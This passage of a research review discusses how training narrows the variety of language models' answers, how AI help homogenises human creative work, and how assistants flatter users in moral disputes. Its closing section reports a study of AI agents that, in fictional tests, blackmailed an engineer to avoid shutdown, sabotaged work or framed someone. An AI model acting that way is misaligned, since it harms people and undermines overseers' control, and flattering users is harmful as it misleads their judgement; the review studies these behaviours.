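Finally, Fortier and colleagues gave prompts to base models, which have had no further training. When the models continued the text "Here is a metaphor about time", their comparisons varied widely and included a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before this text, Llama compared time to a river in 87 per cent of its answers, and two other base models converged on a thief. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies a convergence that base models already contain.

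The experiments cover metaphors on only five topics, and the fine-tuning used one fairly small model. A base model is also an imperfect record of what people write. As the Olmo 3 recipe showed, developers may mix instructions and worked answers into the text-prediction stage, and the web now contains a good deal of text written by AI assistants. A base model that becomes predictable after "Happy to help" may have learned this partly from earlier assistants.

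The experiment with the worm and the rubber band also shows that a base model's favourite answers needn't dominate. A base model can continue a text in many voices, and training it as an assistant largely confines it to one. Parikh's results fit this. Given a short list of the most popular answers in each category, base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, against 17 per cent by chance. Yet Olmo 3.1 32B never picked "serendipity" as a base model, but picked it in 14 per cent of answers after supervised fine-tuning and 7 per cent after preference training.

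### What the examples contribute

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove that if p is the distribution of the example answers and q is the model's, their collision probabilities can differ by at most

√KL(p ‖ q)

A model that imitates its examples closely enough must be about as varied as they are. If the divergence between the model and its examples is 0.01, the gap in variety can't exceed 0.1. Skobelev and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning four models on people's answers to opinion surveys. Three of the four started with collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times as high as people's, and with enough examples all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, one model started out more varied than people, and fine-tuning made it less varied.

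How varied an assistant's answers are therefore depends heavily on where its training examples came from. Karouzos and colleagues point out that the 2.3 million examples for Olmo 3 Think came from just two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and then trained on examples from a wider range of sources, and it regained a median of 40 per cent of the lost variety. Some of those sources were GPT models that had gone through preference training. A loss of variety that appears during one model's supervised training may have begun in another model's preference training, and studies that follow a single model from stage to stage can't detect this.

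Karouzos and colleagues also studied versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning. These kept 93 per cent of the base model's variety on average. Strong pressure to raise a score evidently doesn't reduce variety in everything a model writes, but it can reduce variety in the task being scored. On school maths problems, the final reinforcement-learning stage of the Instruct model removed 37 per cent of the base model's variety, as training concentrated the model's answers on the most common correct method.

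Losing some variety does no harm, because base models' answers vary partly through mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38 per cent of the decline in variety remained on one set of programming problems and 83 per cent on a test of following precise instructions. In creative writing, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6, yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. The models that skipped the earlier stages kept their variety but won only about half of these comparisons.

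Preference training is thus a cause of homogeneity, but probably not the largest one in these models. Training on a narrow set of examples to imitate reduces variety more, and it builds on answers that the base model already tended to give. Imitation training also optimises a score, but that score would preserve variety if the examples were varied. Raters' preferences explain why a model might lose variety even if its examples were perfectly balanced, and they account for part of the decline that researchers have measured.

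### Asking for several answers

The simplest remedy is to ask for more than one answer. In Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, the model writes five responses and states a probability for each. They reason that sharpening pushes a model towards the most typical reply to a request. If the request is "tell me a joke about coffee", that reply is one particular joke, but if the request is for a range of jokes, the model has to give different ones to reply in the typical way.

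In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests, and larger models gained more. After preference training, the Tülu model kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety with verbalized sampling, compared with 24 per cent with direct requests. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes 1.83 when the model wrote them separately and 3.01 when it used verbalized sampling.

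The stated probabilities may not matter much. When the model listed five jokes without probabilities, people rated the pairs at 2.93, almost as high as with them. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers. For poems, though, Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling had a clearer advantage over a simple list, at 2.39 against 2.07.

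Lists work partly because models can describe a range of answers better than they can produce it one answer at a time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 separate times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It chose 42 in 78 per cent of its replies. When they told it to avoid 42, it chose 37 more than half the time. Yet it could describe the requested distributions almost perfectly in a single reply.

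Rewording a request also helps, though how much is less clear. When asking models for metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues told them to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid whatever most models would say. The answers' embeddings became much more spread out, and the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers the team could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. The researchers didn't test whether the metaphors were any good.

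Asking language models for something unusual can replace one common answer with another. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan made up 78 per cent of the answers. The answers did vary more than for the plain request, with 12 different fruits instead of 4. But a thousand students who each ask for an unusual argument may still receive the same few.

These results weaken the earlier claim that only new training methods can restore variety. But users have to make such requests themselves unless the company builds them into its product. A manager with a dozen assessments to finish is unlikely to ask for five versions of each and read them all.

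### Training for variety

Developers can also change what they reward. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods, including DivPO, which selects training answers that are good but rare, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

Variety is a property of a set of answers, but Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) show in *Sample What You Say* that scoring the whole set isn't enough to teach it. A common form of reinforcement learning has the model write a group of answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer gets the group's score, none is above average and the model learns nothing.

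Their solution gives each answer its own reward, equal to

2 × (target share of that answer − its share among the other answers in the group)

The developer might want to restore the original shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the student's three arguments. The sharpened model gives the first argument 78 per cent of the time, so each use of it receives a reward of about 2 × (0.60 − 0.78), or −0.36. Each use of the second receives about 0.20, and each use of the third about 0.16. Training then makes the first argument less common and the others more common until the shares match the target.

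Arabi and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model. Before training, the model gave heads a probability of 68 per cent when asked to flip a coin that should land on heads 0.5 per cent of the time. Training reduced this to 4 per cent. The model also improved on types of distribution it hadn't trained on, though large errors remained. It largely kept its general abilities.

A cheaper change is to keep more than one example answer for each prompt. Developers often have a model generate many answers, then train on the one with the highest reward. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, show that this can cause a lasting loss of variety, and that generating more candidates can make it worse. Choosing several at random preserves the range of the candidates. The best number to keep, they calculate, is

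√(V₁/V₂ × C₁/C₂)

where V₁ is how much the training loss varies between answers to one prompt, V₂ is how much it varies between prompts, C₁ is the cost of a new prompt and C₂ the cost of another answer. If the two kinds of variation are equal and a prompt costs 25 times as much as an answer, a developer should keep five answers per prompt. Random selection also keeps the bad answers, so Amin and colleagues offer another method that selects for both quality and coverage.

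All these methods need somebody to decide what variety is worth having. For a coin flip, the right distribution is part of the request, and for a simulated survey, developers can take it from real respondents. No such target exists for essays about money and happiness. A developer could aim to match the range of arguments that people make, but bad arguments would then appear as often as people make them. Giving every argument an equal share would give weak ones as much space as strong ones. Rewarding rarity would also reward ideas that are rare because they are bad, unless another part of the score measures quality.

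## Creativity of one work and variety across many

Variety belongs to a whole set of works, so it can fall even as each work improves. A teacher could give every essay in a class a good mark for creativity and still find the set monotonous. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, give the example of a popular interior design tip to put a mirror opposite a window. The mirror makes each room look brighter, but the rooms start to look alike.

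Suppose thirty students are writing about money and happiness. Without help, they would spread evenly over ten arguments and average 6 out of 10 for creativity. An AI assistant then offers all of them a new argument that none of them had thought of. Twenty students use it, and the other ten each keep a different one of the original arguments. Each marker reads only one essay, and those who see the new argument find it fresh and give it 7. The average mark rises to 6.7, while the effective number of arguments falls from 10 to 2.2. No essay got worse, and no marker could have noticed the loss of variety from reading a single essay.

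### An early experiment with short stories

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found this pattern among 293 people in the UK, recruited online without regard to writing skill. Each person wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Of these writers, 95 worked alone, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. Every request on a given topic sent GPT-4 the same one-line instruction. Writers couldn't change this instruction or paste the ideas into their stories. About 88 per cent of those who could ask for ideas requested at least one.

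Another 600 people then rated six stories each on nine-point scales, before learning which writers had used AI. The novelty score averaged ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. The usefulness score covered how well the story suited its audience, whether it could grow into a book, and how likely a publisher was to develop it. The table shows how the scores of AI-assisted stories differed from those of stories written without AI.

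| Measure | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Rated novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Rated usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100 scale) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

Raters also found the stories in the five-idea group better written and more enjoyable, though no funnier.

Weaker writers gained most from AI. Before writing, everyone had listed ten words as different from one another as possible, a quick test of creative ability. People who did well on the test wrote highly rated stories without AI, and their ratings were no higher with it. Among those who did badly, access to five AI-generated ideas raised ratings of novelty by 10.7 per cent, usefulness by 11.5 per cent and how well written the story was by up to 26.6 per cent. These gains brought them level with the strongest writers.

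The rise in similarity is easy to overstate. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the others in its group. Unaided stories already scored about 90 out of 100 for similarity, so a rise of 0.87 points is less than 1 per cent. They also express the rise as 10.7 per cent of the range of scores among the unaided stories, which Wan and Kalman, among others, have repeated as a 10.7 per cent rise in similarity. Measured more fairly, against the ordinary spread of scores between stories, the rise is about half a standard deviation, which a reader would struggle to see in any two stories.

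The stories were also about 5 per cent closer to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that the ideas anchored the writers who received them. Each rater read only two stories per topic, so a plot that GPT-4 had suggested to dozens of writers could still seem original.

### A social dilemma, and when it doesn't arise

Doshi and Hauser compare this pattern to a *social dilemma*, in which each person does better by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. The next table gives one writer's payoffs in an invented example. She gains 2 points from using AI because it improves her stories. If most writers use it, readers tire of similar stories and buy fewer of them, so every writer loses 3 points.

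| | Most others write alone | Most others use AI |
|---|---|---|
| She writes alone | 6 | 3 |
| She uses AI | 8 | 5 |

A writer gains 2 points by using AI, whatever the others do. If every writer therefore uses it, they all end up with 5 points instead of 6. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a similar pattern in science, citing Hao and colleagues' finding that researchers who use AI produce more and are cited more, while the range of topics that scientists study narrows.

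The dilemma depends on the size of the gain, whether variety has value, and who bears the loss. If AI were worth 4 points to each writer, universal use would leave them all with 7, and they would be right to accept a narrower collection. Sameness does no harm where variety has no value. For example, thirty patients who ask about the safe dose of a medicine should all get the same answer. If only readers suffer from the sameness, the writers face no dilemma, because they gain at the readers' expense and have no reason of their own to stop using AI.

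It also disappears if writers can earn more by being different. Suppose readers paid extra for a story unlike the rest, so that writing without AI while the others used it earned her 6 points, compared with 5 for using it too. Some writers would then give up AI or look for a more unusual model. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, uses a game-theoretic model to argue that such competition selects for diverse AI models, so homogeneity is unlikely to persist in competitive markets. Raghavan tested the idea by having language models play Scattergories, a word game that rewards only answers that are both correct and unique.

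The best model on a benchmark can be a poor choice in such a game. For example, one model might always give the same answer, which is correct 90 per cent of the time, while another picks at random from ten answers, each correct 80 per cent of the time. The first model wins any test that scores answers one at a time. But two players who both use it always duplicate each other and score nothing, while two players who use the second each score on 72 per cent of turns.

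However, competition only helps where people are worse off when their work resembles other people's. A student's grade doesn't fall because students at other schools made the same argument, and the manager's employer never sees the assessments that other firms' managers wrote. Switching to another company's model may not help much either, since different models often give similar answers.

Doshi and Hauser didn't test whether writers would fall into the dilemma, because a better-rated story earned its writer nothing extra. Their results suggest that the incentive to use AI ideas may be weak at first. Writers with access to these ideas rated their own stories no more highly than writers without access rated theirs, and people who thought less of their stories were no more likely to have asked for ideas. Writers may notice the benefit only when they see their sales or grades.

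### What later studies found

In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working alone. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as d = 0.334, meaning that AI raised similarity by about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen work made with AI is more typical of its group than a randomly chosen unaided work is of its own about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI had no effect.

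The effect is therefore real but small, and somewhat smaller than the one Doshi and Hauser found. The effect remained when de Rooij and Biskjaer varied their analysis. They also checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results, and concluded that it didn't explain the effect. Tests for publication bias aren't very sensitive with only 19 studies, so the true average could still be a little lower.

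The average also hides differences between tasks. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest when people looked for solutions to a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. This may be because a defined problem has fewer sensible answers, so the answers an assistant gives most often cover more of them, and people can more easily use its suggestions unchanged.

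Those averages can't show whether each person's thinking narrows or whether different people receive the same ideas. In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (2024), Anderson, Shah and Kreminski separated the two possibilities by collecting many ideas from each person. They asked 33 people questions such as how to make a stuffed toy more fun and what would happen if gravity became very weak. Everyone answered half the questions with ChatGPT and half with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards that gives cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside down".

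People's ideas were closer to the average of everyone's ideas when they used ChatGPT (a distance of 0.24) than when they used the cards (0.28). But each person's own list was about as varied with either tool, and the ChatGPT lists were longer and covered 27 per cent more categories, so a user looking at her own list would have seen plenty of variety. Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gave similar ideas to different people rather than making individuals fixate on one idea. Most participants had pasted the task into ChatGPT word for word, which would make similar replies more likely.

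The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant. Nobody in the study worked without a tool, so the difference may have arisen because the cards made people's ideas more varied than usual, not because ChatGPT made them less varied.

### After the AI is gone

If people only borrow an assistant's ideas, their work should become varied again when they stop using it. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two randomised experiments with 1,100 people. In the first, 460 people had two minutes per round to think of creative uses for objects such as a tyre or a bottle. For three rounds, one group worked alone, another saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, and a third saw seven strategies from GPT-4o based on SCAMPER, a brainstorming technique. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and did a final round alone.

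In that final round, the ideas of people who had seen the strategies were less original than those of people who had worked alone throughout. Their individual lists were also less varied, and Kumar and colleagues report that ideas across the group remained more alike. People who had seen ready-made ideas showed no significant lasting difference.

More surprisingly, the ideas from the group given ready-made suggestions were no more alike than those from the other groups, even while people could see the suggestions. They seem to have made little use of GPT-4o's suggestions, which scored nearly half a point higher for originality, on a five-point scale, than the ideas they submitted. Kumar and colleagues also drew the seven suggestions at random from a pool of 20 for each object, so different people saw different lists.

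The second experiment used word puzzles with a single right answer, such as finding the word that goes with "shelf", "log" and "worm" ("book"). It tested whether help carries over to later work done alone, but it couldn't measure variety. When later working alone, people who had received hints from the AI solved 10.6 percentage points fewer of the puzzles than people who had never had help. Those who had been given the answers did about as well as the unaided group.

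A one-minute gap can't show that people lose an ability. The strategies and hints took longer to read than plain answers, so tiredness could explain part of the decline, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. The similarity that lasted also came from a shared method, so a teacher who taught SCAMPER to a whole class might produce the same effect.

*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) covers a longer period but only 61 college students. Those who used ChatGPT did better on creative tasks over five days. When they worked without it on the seventh day and again on the thirtieth, their performance returned to its original level, but their work remained more homogeneous. If that result holds up, the loss of variety across people's work outlasts the benefit to each person. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the loss persists, though Dolan notes that they had few studies to draw on.

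### Experiments in which variety held up or rose

Wan and Kalman suspected that Doshi and Hauser's writers had converged because their ideas all came from the same instruction. When they sent that instruction to GPT-4 thirty times on the topic of another planet, the plots had an average similarity of 91 out of 100. They then had GPT-4o write 300 plots in the voices of ten invented personas with different backgrounds and tastes. Plots from different personas had an average similarity of 83. The most distinctive persona was Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, whose plots included characters who had to communicate with aliens through balloon animals.

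They gave these plots to people writing under much the same conditions as before, and analysed 97 stories. Similarity was 0.49 points lower with one plot, and 0.36 lower with up to five, than among stories by people who wrote alone. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Wan and Kalman estimated that the study had only a 55 per cent chance of detecting effects of the size they observed. Even so, the margins of error suggest that increases in similarity as large as Doshi and Hauser's are unlikely. One further analysis found significantly more variety in the one-plot group, but a more cautious version of it didn't.

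The two experiments used different models as well as different prompts, so the comparison would be stronger if Wan and Kalman had also given some writers plots generated from the single instruction. They analysed the stories' variety and vocabulary but not whether readers found them creative, so the personas might have preserved variety while somewhat reducing quality.

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) report an experiment in which variety rose. They had 844 people from 48 countries think of creative uses for everyday objects. Before giving an idea, each person ranked six examples by creativity. In the control group, all six came from earlier participants, and each new idea joined the examples for the next person. In other groups, ChatGPT wrote some or many of the examples.

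Seeing many AI examples made the groups' ideas more varied but no more creative. In the control group, ideas grew more alike along the chain of participants because people followed one another. AI examples counteracted this by bringing in ideas from outside the chain. The result therefore doesn't contradict experiments in which people in the comparison group worked alone. A brainstorming team that already shares its ideas may benefit from an outside source, while thirty students who would have worked separately may lose variety by consulting the same one. The participants also saw AI examples only in passing and couldn't ask for more, unlike people drafting an essay with an assistant.

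In a study outside the laboratory, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* reports that artists who adopted AI image generators contributed more novel ideas than artists who didn't, particularly after the release of Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone could download and modify. However, the artists chose whether to adopt the tools, and the more inventive ones may have been keener to try them. Visual artists can also adapt an open model to their own style, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers couldn't change their prompt.

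The way people divide the work with AI also matters. Wan and Kalman cite an experiment by Chen and Chan in which advertisements became more alike when people used AI, and the effect was nearly twice as large when AI wrote the text as when it reviewed people's drafts. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of research on creativity, describes evidence that an AI partner improved individual creativity on simple tasks but reduced it on complex ones, where people fixated on its suggestions.

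### Optimisation or a shared source?

Many of these results make sense if we separate how alike an assistant's suggestions are from how often people use them. Suppose each person uses the assistant's idea with probability a and otherwise uses their own. The chance that two people end up with the same idea is

a²S + 2a(1 − a)M + (1 − a)²H

where S is the chance that two of the assistant's suggestions match, H is the chance that two people's own ideas match, and M is the chance that a suggestion matches a person's own idea.

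Let H and M both be 0.05. If half the people use the suggestions and S is 0.4, the chance of a match rises from 0.05 to about 0.14. If only a fifth of them do, it rises to 0.06, which may be what happened when Kumar and colleagues' participants ignored most of the ideas they saw. Varied personas work by lowering S. If S is only 0.02, because the suggestions vary more than people's own ideas, and half the people use them, the chance falls to 0.04.

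The formula also separates the effect of sharing a source from the effect of optimisation. Suppose that before preference training the same assistant had an S of 0.2, and half the people still used its suggestions. The chance of a match would then be 0.09, so sharing a source would account for the rise from 0.05 to 0.09, and training for the further rise to 0.14. Doshi and Hauser's experiment and the studies in the meta-analysis compared people who had AI with people who didn't. These comparisons measure only the combined effect, so they can't show that the pursuit of scores made people's work more alike.

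People can share a source without their ideas converging. Everyone in Anderson and colleagues' study drew from the same deck of cards, yet their ideas varied more with the cards than with ChatGPT. Anderson and colleagues suggest that users have to work out for themselves how a card such as "Destroy the most important thing" applies to a stuffed toy, and they do so differently. ChatGPT's suggestions already look like finished answers. Raters tend to reward complete answers, so preference training could raise a as well as S, but the experiment didn't compare models with different training.

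The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Padmakumar and He, which Anderson and colleagues describe. People wrote short argumentative essays with help from either the base model GPT-3 or InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. Only the essays written with InstructGPT became more alike in wording and content. Since everyone within each group used the same model, sharing a model alone can't explain the difference.

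Something about the training evidently mattered, but the experiment doesn't show what. InstructGPT had learned from example answers as well as from raters' preferences, and when researchers compared the training stages of open models, they often found that the examples reduced variety more than the preferences did. People may also have accepted more text from InstructGPT because it was easier to use, which could explain the result even if its suggestions were no more alike than GPT-3's.

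Abdulhai and colleagues found that language models can make writing converge without giving every writer the same idea. They had models from three companies revise 86 essays about self-driving cars, which students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, using feedback from human experts. When the students revised their own essays using the same feedback, their changes were small and went in different directions. The models made larger changes, and all three moved the essays in the same direction, into a region of the embedding space that no human essay had occupied. Because the original essays were all different, this common direction must have come from the models. But all three models were fully trained assistants, so the comparison can't separate the effect of optimising for scores from that of overlapping training data.

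A better test would give writers suggestions from successive training stages of one model, using the same prompts, and record which suggestions they took. Olmo 3's published checkpoints would make this possible. If writers took suggestions equally often at every stage, but their work became more alike once the model had undergone preference training, then training the model to win raters' approval would be the likely cause.

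## Moral judgement and the answers people approve of

Preference training steers an assistant towards answers that people approve of, but good moral advice is sometimes unwelcome. A manager who asks whether she was fair to an employee may need to hear that she wasn't, even if raters would mark that answer down. Ratings can also be a poor guide when people disagree about what is right. A developer who notices these problems might train the assistant on a moral test instead, but its score could then rise without its judgement improving.

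### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much. Early research dealt with factual claims, such as whether a model would agree that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, as when it answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

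Researchers tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top comment on every post had blamed the poster, but on average the models said the poster was not in the wrong 51 per cent of the time. In a separate test using statements about actions such as forging a former supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action in 47 per cent of the replies that clearly took a side.

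The Reddit figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Cheng and colleagues explain in their 2025 preprint that the models had to choose between two verdicts, so a model that guessed would also have cleared about half the posters. The models also all date from 2025 or earlier.

The experiments on people are more informative. In two of them, 1,605 Americans each imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

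Everyone then rated the reply, how right they had been, and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows the estimated effect of a flattering reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
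| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of people apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50 per cent after a flattering one. Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be part of the reason. Participants who thought a human had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought an AI had, but it influenced them no more.

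The experiments had no neutral adviser, so some of the difference may come from disapproving replies making people more apologetic. In the real disputes, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the people who became more willing to apologise may have had little to apologise for. The imagined disputes are better evidence that flattery worsened people's judgement, because the forum had blamed the poster in each one.

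People preferred the replies that had this effect, and preference training relies on ratings like these. Cheng and colleagues infer that such training has probably already made models more flattering. That is plausible, but they produced the flattery with instructions rather than by training a model on the ratings.

### When raters disagree

Suppose an employee asks for a lighter workload for six months while he cares for his father. His colleagues would have to cover for him, and his manager asks an AI assistant whether to agree. Of 100 raters who compare a "yes" answer with a "no" answer, 60 prefer "yes" and 40 prefer "no", and both sides have reasonable arguments.

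Reward models usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer a to answer b is

eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᵇ⁾)

where r(a) and r(b) are the two answers' scores. To fit a 60–40 split, the scores must differ by log(60/40), or about 0.41. If the assistant was equally likely to give either answer before training, the best it can do under preference training is to make the odds of yes against no

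(60/40)^(1/β)

where β is again the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting point.

| β | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

The assistant reproduces the raters' disagreement when β is 1, but gives the majority's answer almost every time when β is 0.1. At that setting, two managers who consulted the assistant would get the same answer 97 per cent of the time, whereas two raters picked at random would agree 52 per cent of the time. By the same arithmetic, a modest preference for flattery among raters could make the assistant flatter users almost constantly.

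Testing for agreement with people makes this worse. An assistant that always says yes agrees with a randomly chosen rater 60 per cent of the time, while one that says yes 60 per cent of the time and no 40 per cent of the time, as the raters do, agrees only 52 per cent of the time. A developer who chooses the version that agrees most with people will therefore choose the one that always says yes, which hides the disagreement among raters.

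In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a general theory of such cases. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model can't observe, such as who the rater is. They prove that a reward model trained on choices affected by hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins.

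With more than two answers, the winner may not be the majority's favourite. Suppose the manager could also agree for one month and then review the arrangement. Sixty raters rank the answers yes, one month, no, and the other forty rank them one month, no, yes. "Yes" wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each alternative, so its average is 60 per cent. "One month" wins 40 per cent against "yes" and 100 per cent against "no", so its average is 70 per cent. The reward model therefore scores the one-month trial higher, even though most raters prefer a plain yes. A trial may be sensible here, but the Borda count would rank it just as high if it were a bad idea that nobody ranked last.

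Comparisons also leave out how much is at stake for each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' ratings. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose including the information makes 80 per cent of users worse off by 1 unit and the other 20 per cent better off by 20 units. The average benefit would be 3.2 units, but 80 per cent of users would still prefer the answer without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

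Merging ratings is often harmless, though. If raters differ only through random noise that affects every answer in the same way, ranking answers by comparisons gives the same order as ranking them by average benefit. The two rankings can differ when some answers matter far more to some people than to others, which is often the case with moral questions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, which shows where raters disagree. They tested it on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness. Judging each answer by the low end of its range cut the share of trick prompts on which the model preferred a harmful reply from 25 to 13 per cent. In a moral dispute, however, this method would favour whichever answer offends the fewest people. It may be better for the assistant to tell the manager that people disagree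 and explain why.

### How uniform is moral advice?

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared models' verdicts with people's on 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. They reworded the posts, because models may have seen the originals in training, and asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given. The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. When people split about evenly, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from people's by 34 percentage points on average. Even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". Their answers still varied somewhat, since a model that always gave the same verdict would have been about 50 points off. Pooling different companies' models reduced the gap only to about 30 points.

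The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values, which included care and honesty, made up 81.6 per cent of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's top ten. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. The comparison is a little unfair, because any single adviser would draw on fewer values than thousands of commenters. But a popular assistant advises far more people than any friend does, so its narrow range of values affects more decisions.

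Newer models show less of a difference in their verdicts. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) gave 500 short moral cases to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. Pairs of models gave the same verdict 91 per cent of the time, and pairs of people 88 per cent. The gap was larger in the reasons they gave. For one group of cases, people and models chose from ten principles, such as avoiding harm and keeping promises. The number of principles that both members of a pair chose, divided by the number that either chose, averaged 0.69 for two models, 0.42 for two people, and 0.35 for a model and a person.

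Only five people took part, and the cases were chosen for clarity, so participants may have disagreed less than usual. Still, a manager who reads an assistant's explanation may learn which considerations to raise as well as what to decide. If every assistant's explanation includes the same considerations, managers may come to overlook others.

How uniform the answers are also depends on the model and the question. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the results of asking each of two OpenAI models 1,000 times for advice on whether to divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save several. The answer from o1-mini was yes 99.2 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o's was yes 41.5 per cent of the time and no 30.7 per cent. When the only way to stop the trolley was to push a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o's answers were more uniform than o1-mini's, with 89 per cent of them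 being no.

Models can hold some moral preferences more strongly than people do and others more weakly. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, which used dilemmas about self-driving cars, most of the GPT-4o models favoured law-abiding people about twice as strongly as humans did, but had weaker preferences about age.

These studies show that moral advice from AI assistants can be uniform, especially in its reasons. Because they all tested finished assistants, they don't show how much of that uniformity comes from training on ratings.

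### Passing a moral test

A model's moral ratings can correlate highly with people's and still differ from them in most cases. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of ChatGPT's ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The ratings were highly correlated but clearly different in 52 of the 60 situations. ChatGPT tended to rate bad actions as worse, and good ones as better, than people did.

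Training on the test itself creates a further problem, which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic had earlier found that AI agents in fictional scenarios sometimes did something seriously wrong to protect themselves or reach a goal. An agent facing shutdown, for example, might blackmail an engineer over an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time across three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training.

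| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which it also reasons about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| Chats in which it advises users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers also selected training examples with the reward model that Anthropic used in preference training, which worked even less well than the method that reached 15 per cent. They believe the reward model was a poor measure of proper behaviour in these situations, which is direct evidence that a score based on preferences can miss a moral difference.

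Training on cases like the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests, but not on automated audits that covered a wider range of situations. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic hadn't trained on such cases. Among the experimental models, the one trained on advice to users did best overall on an older version of the audit.

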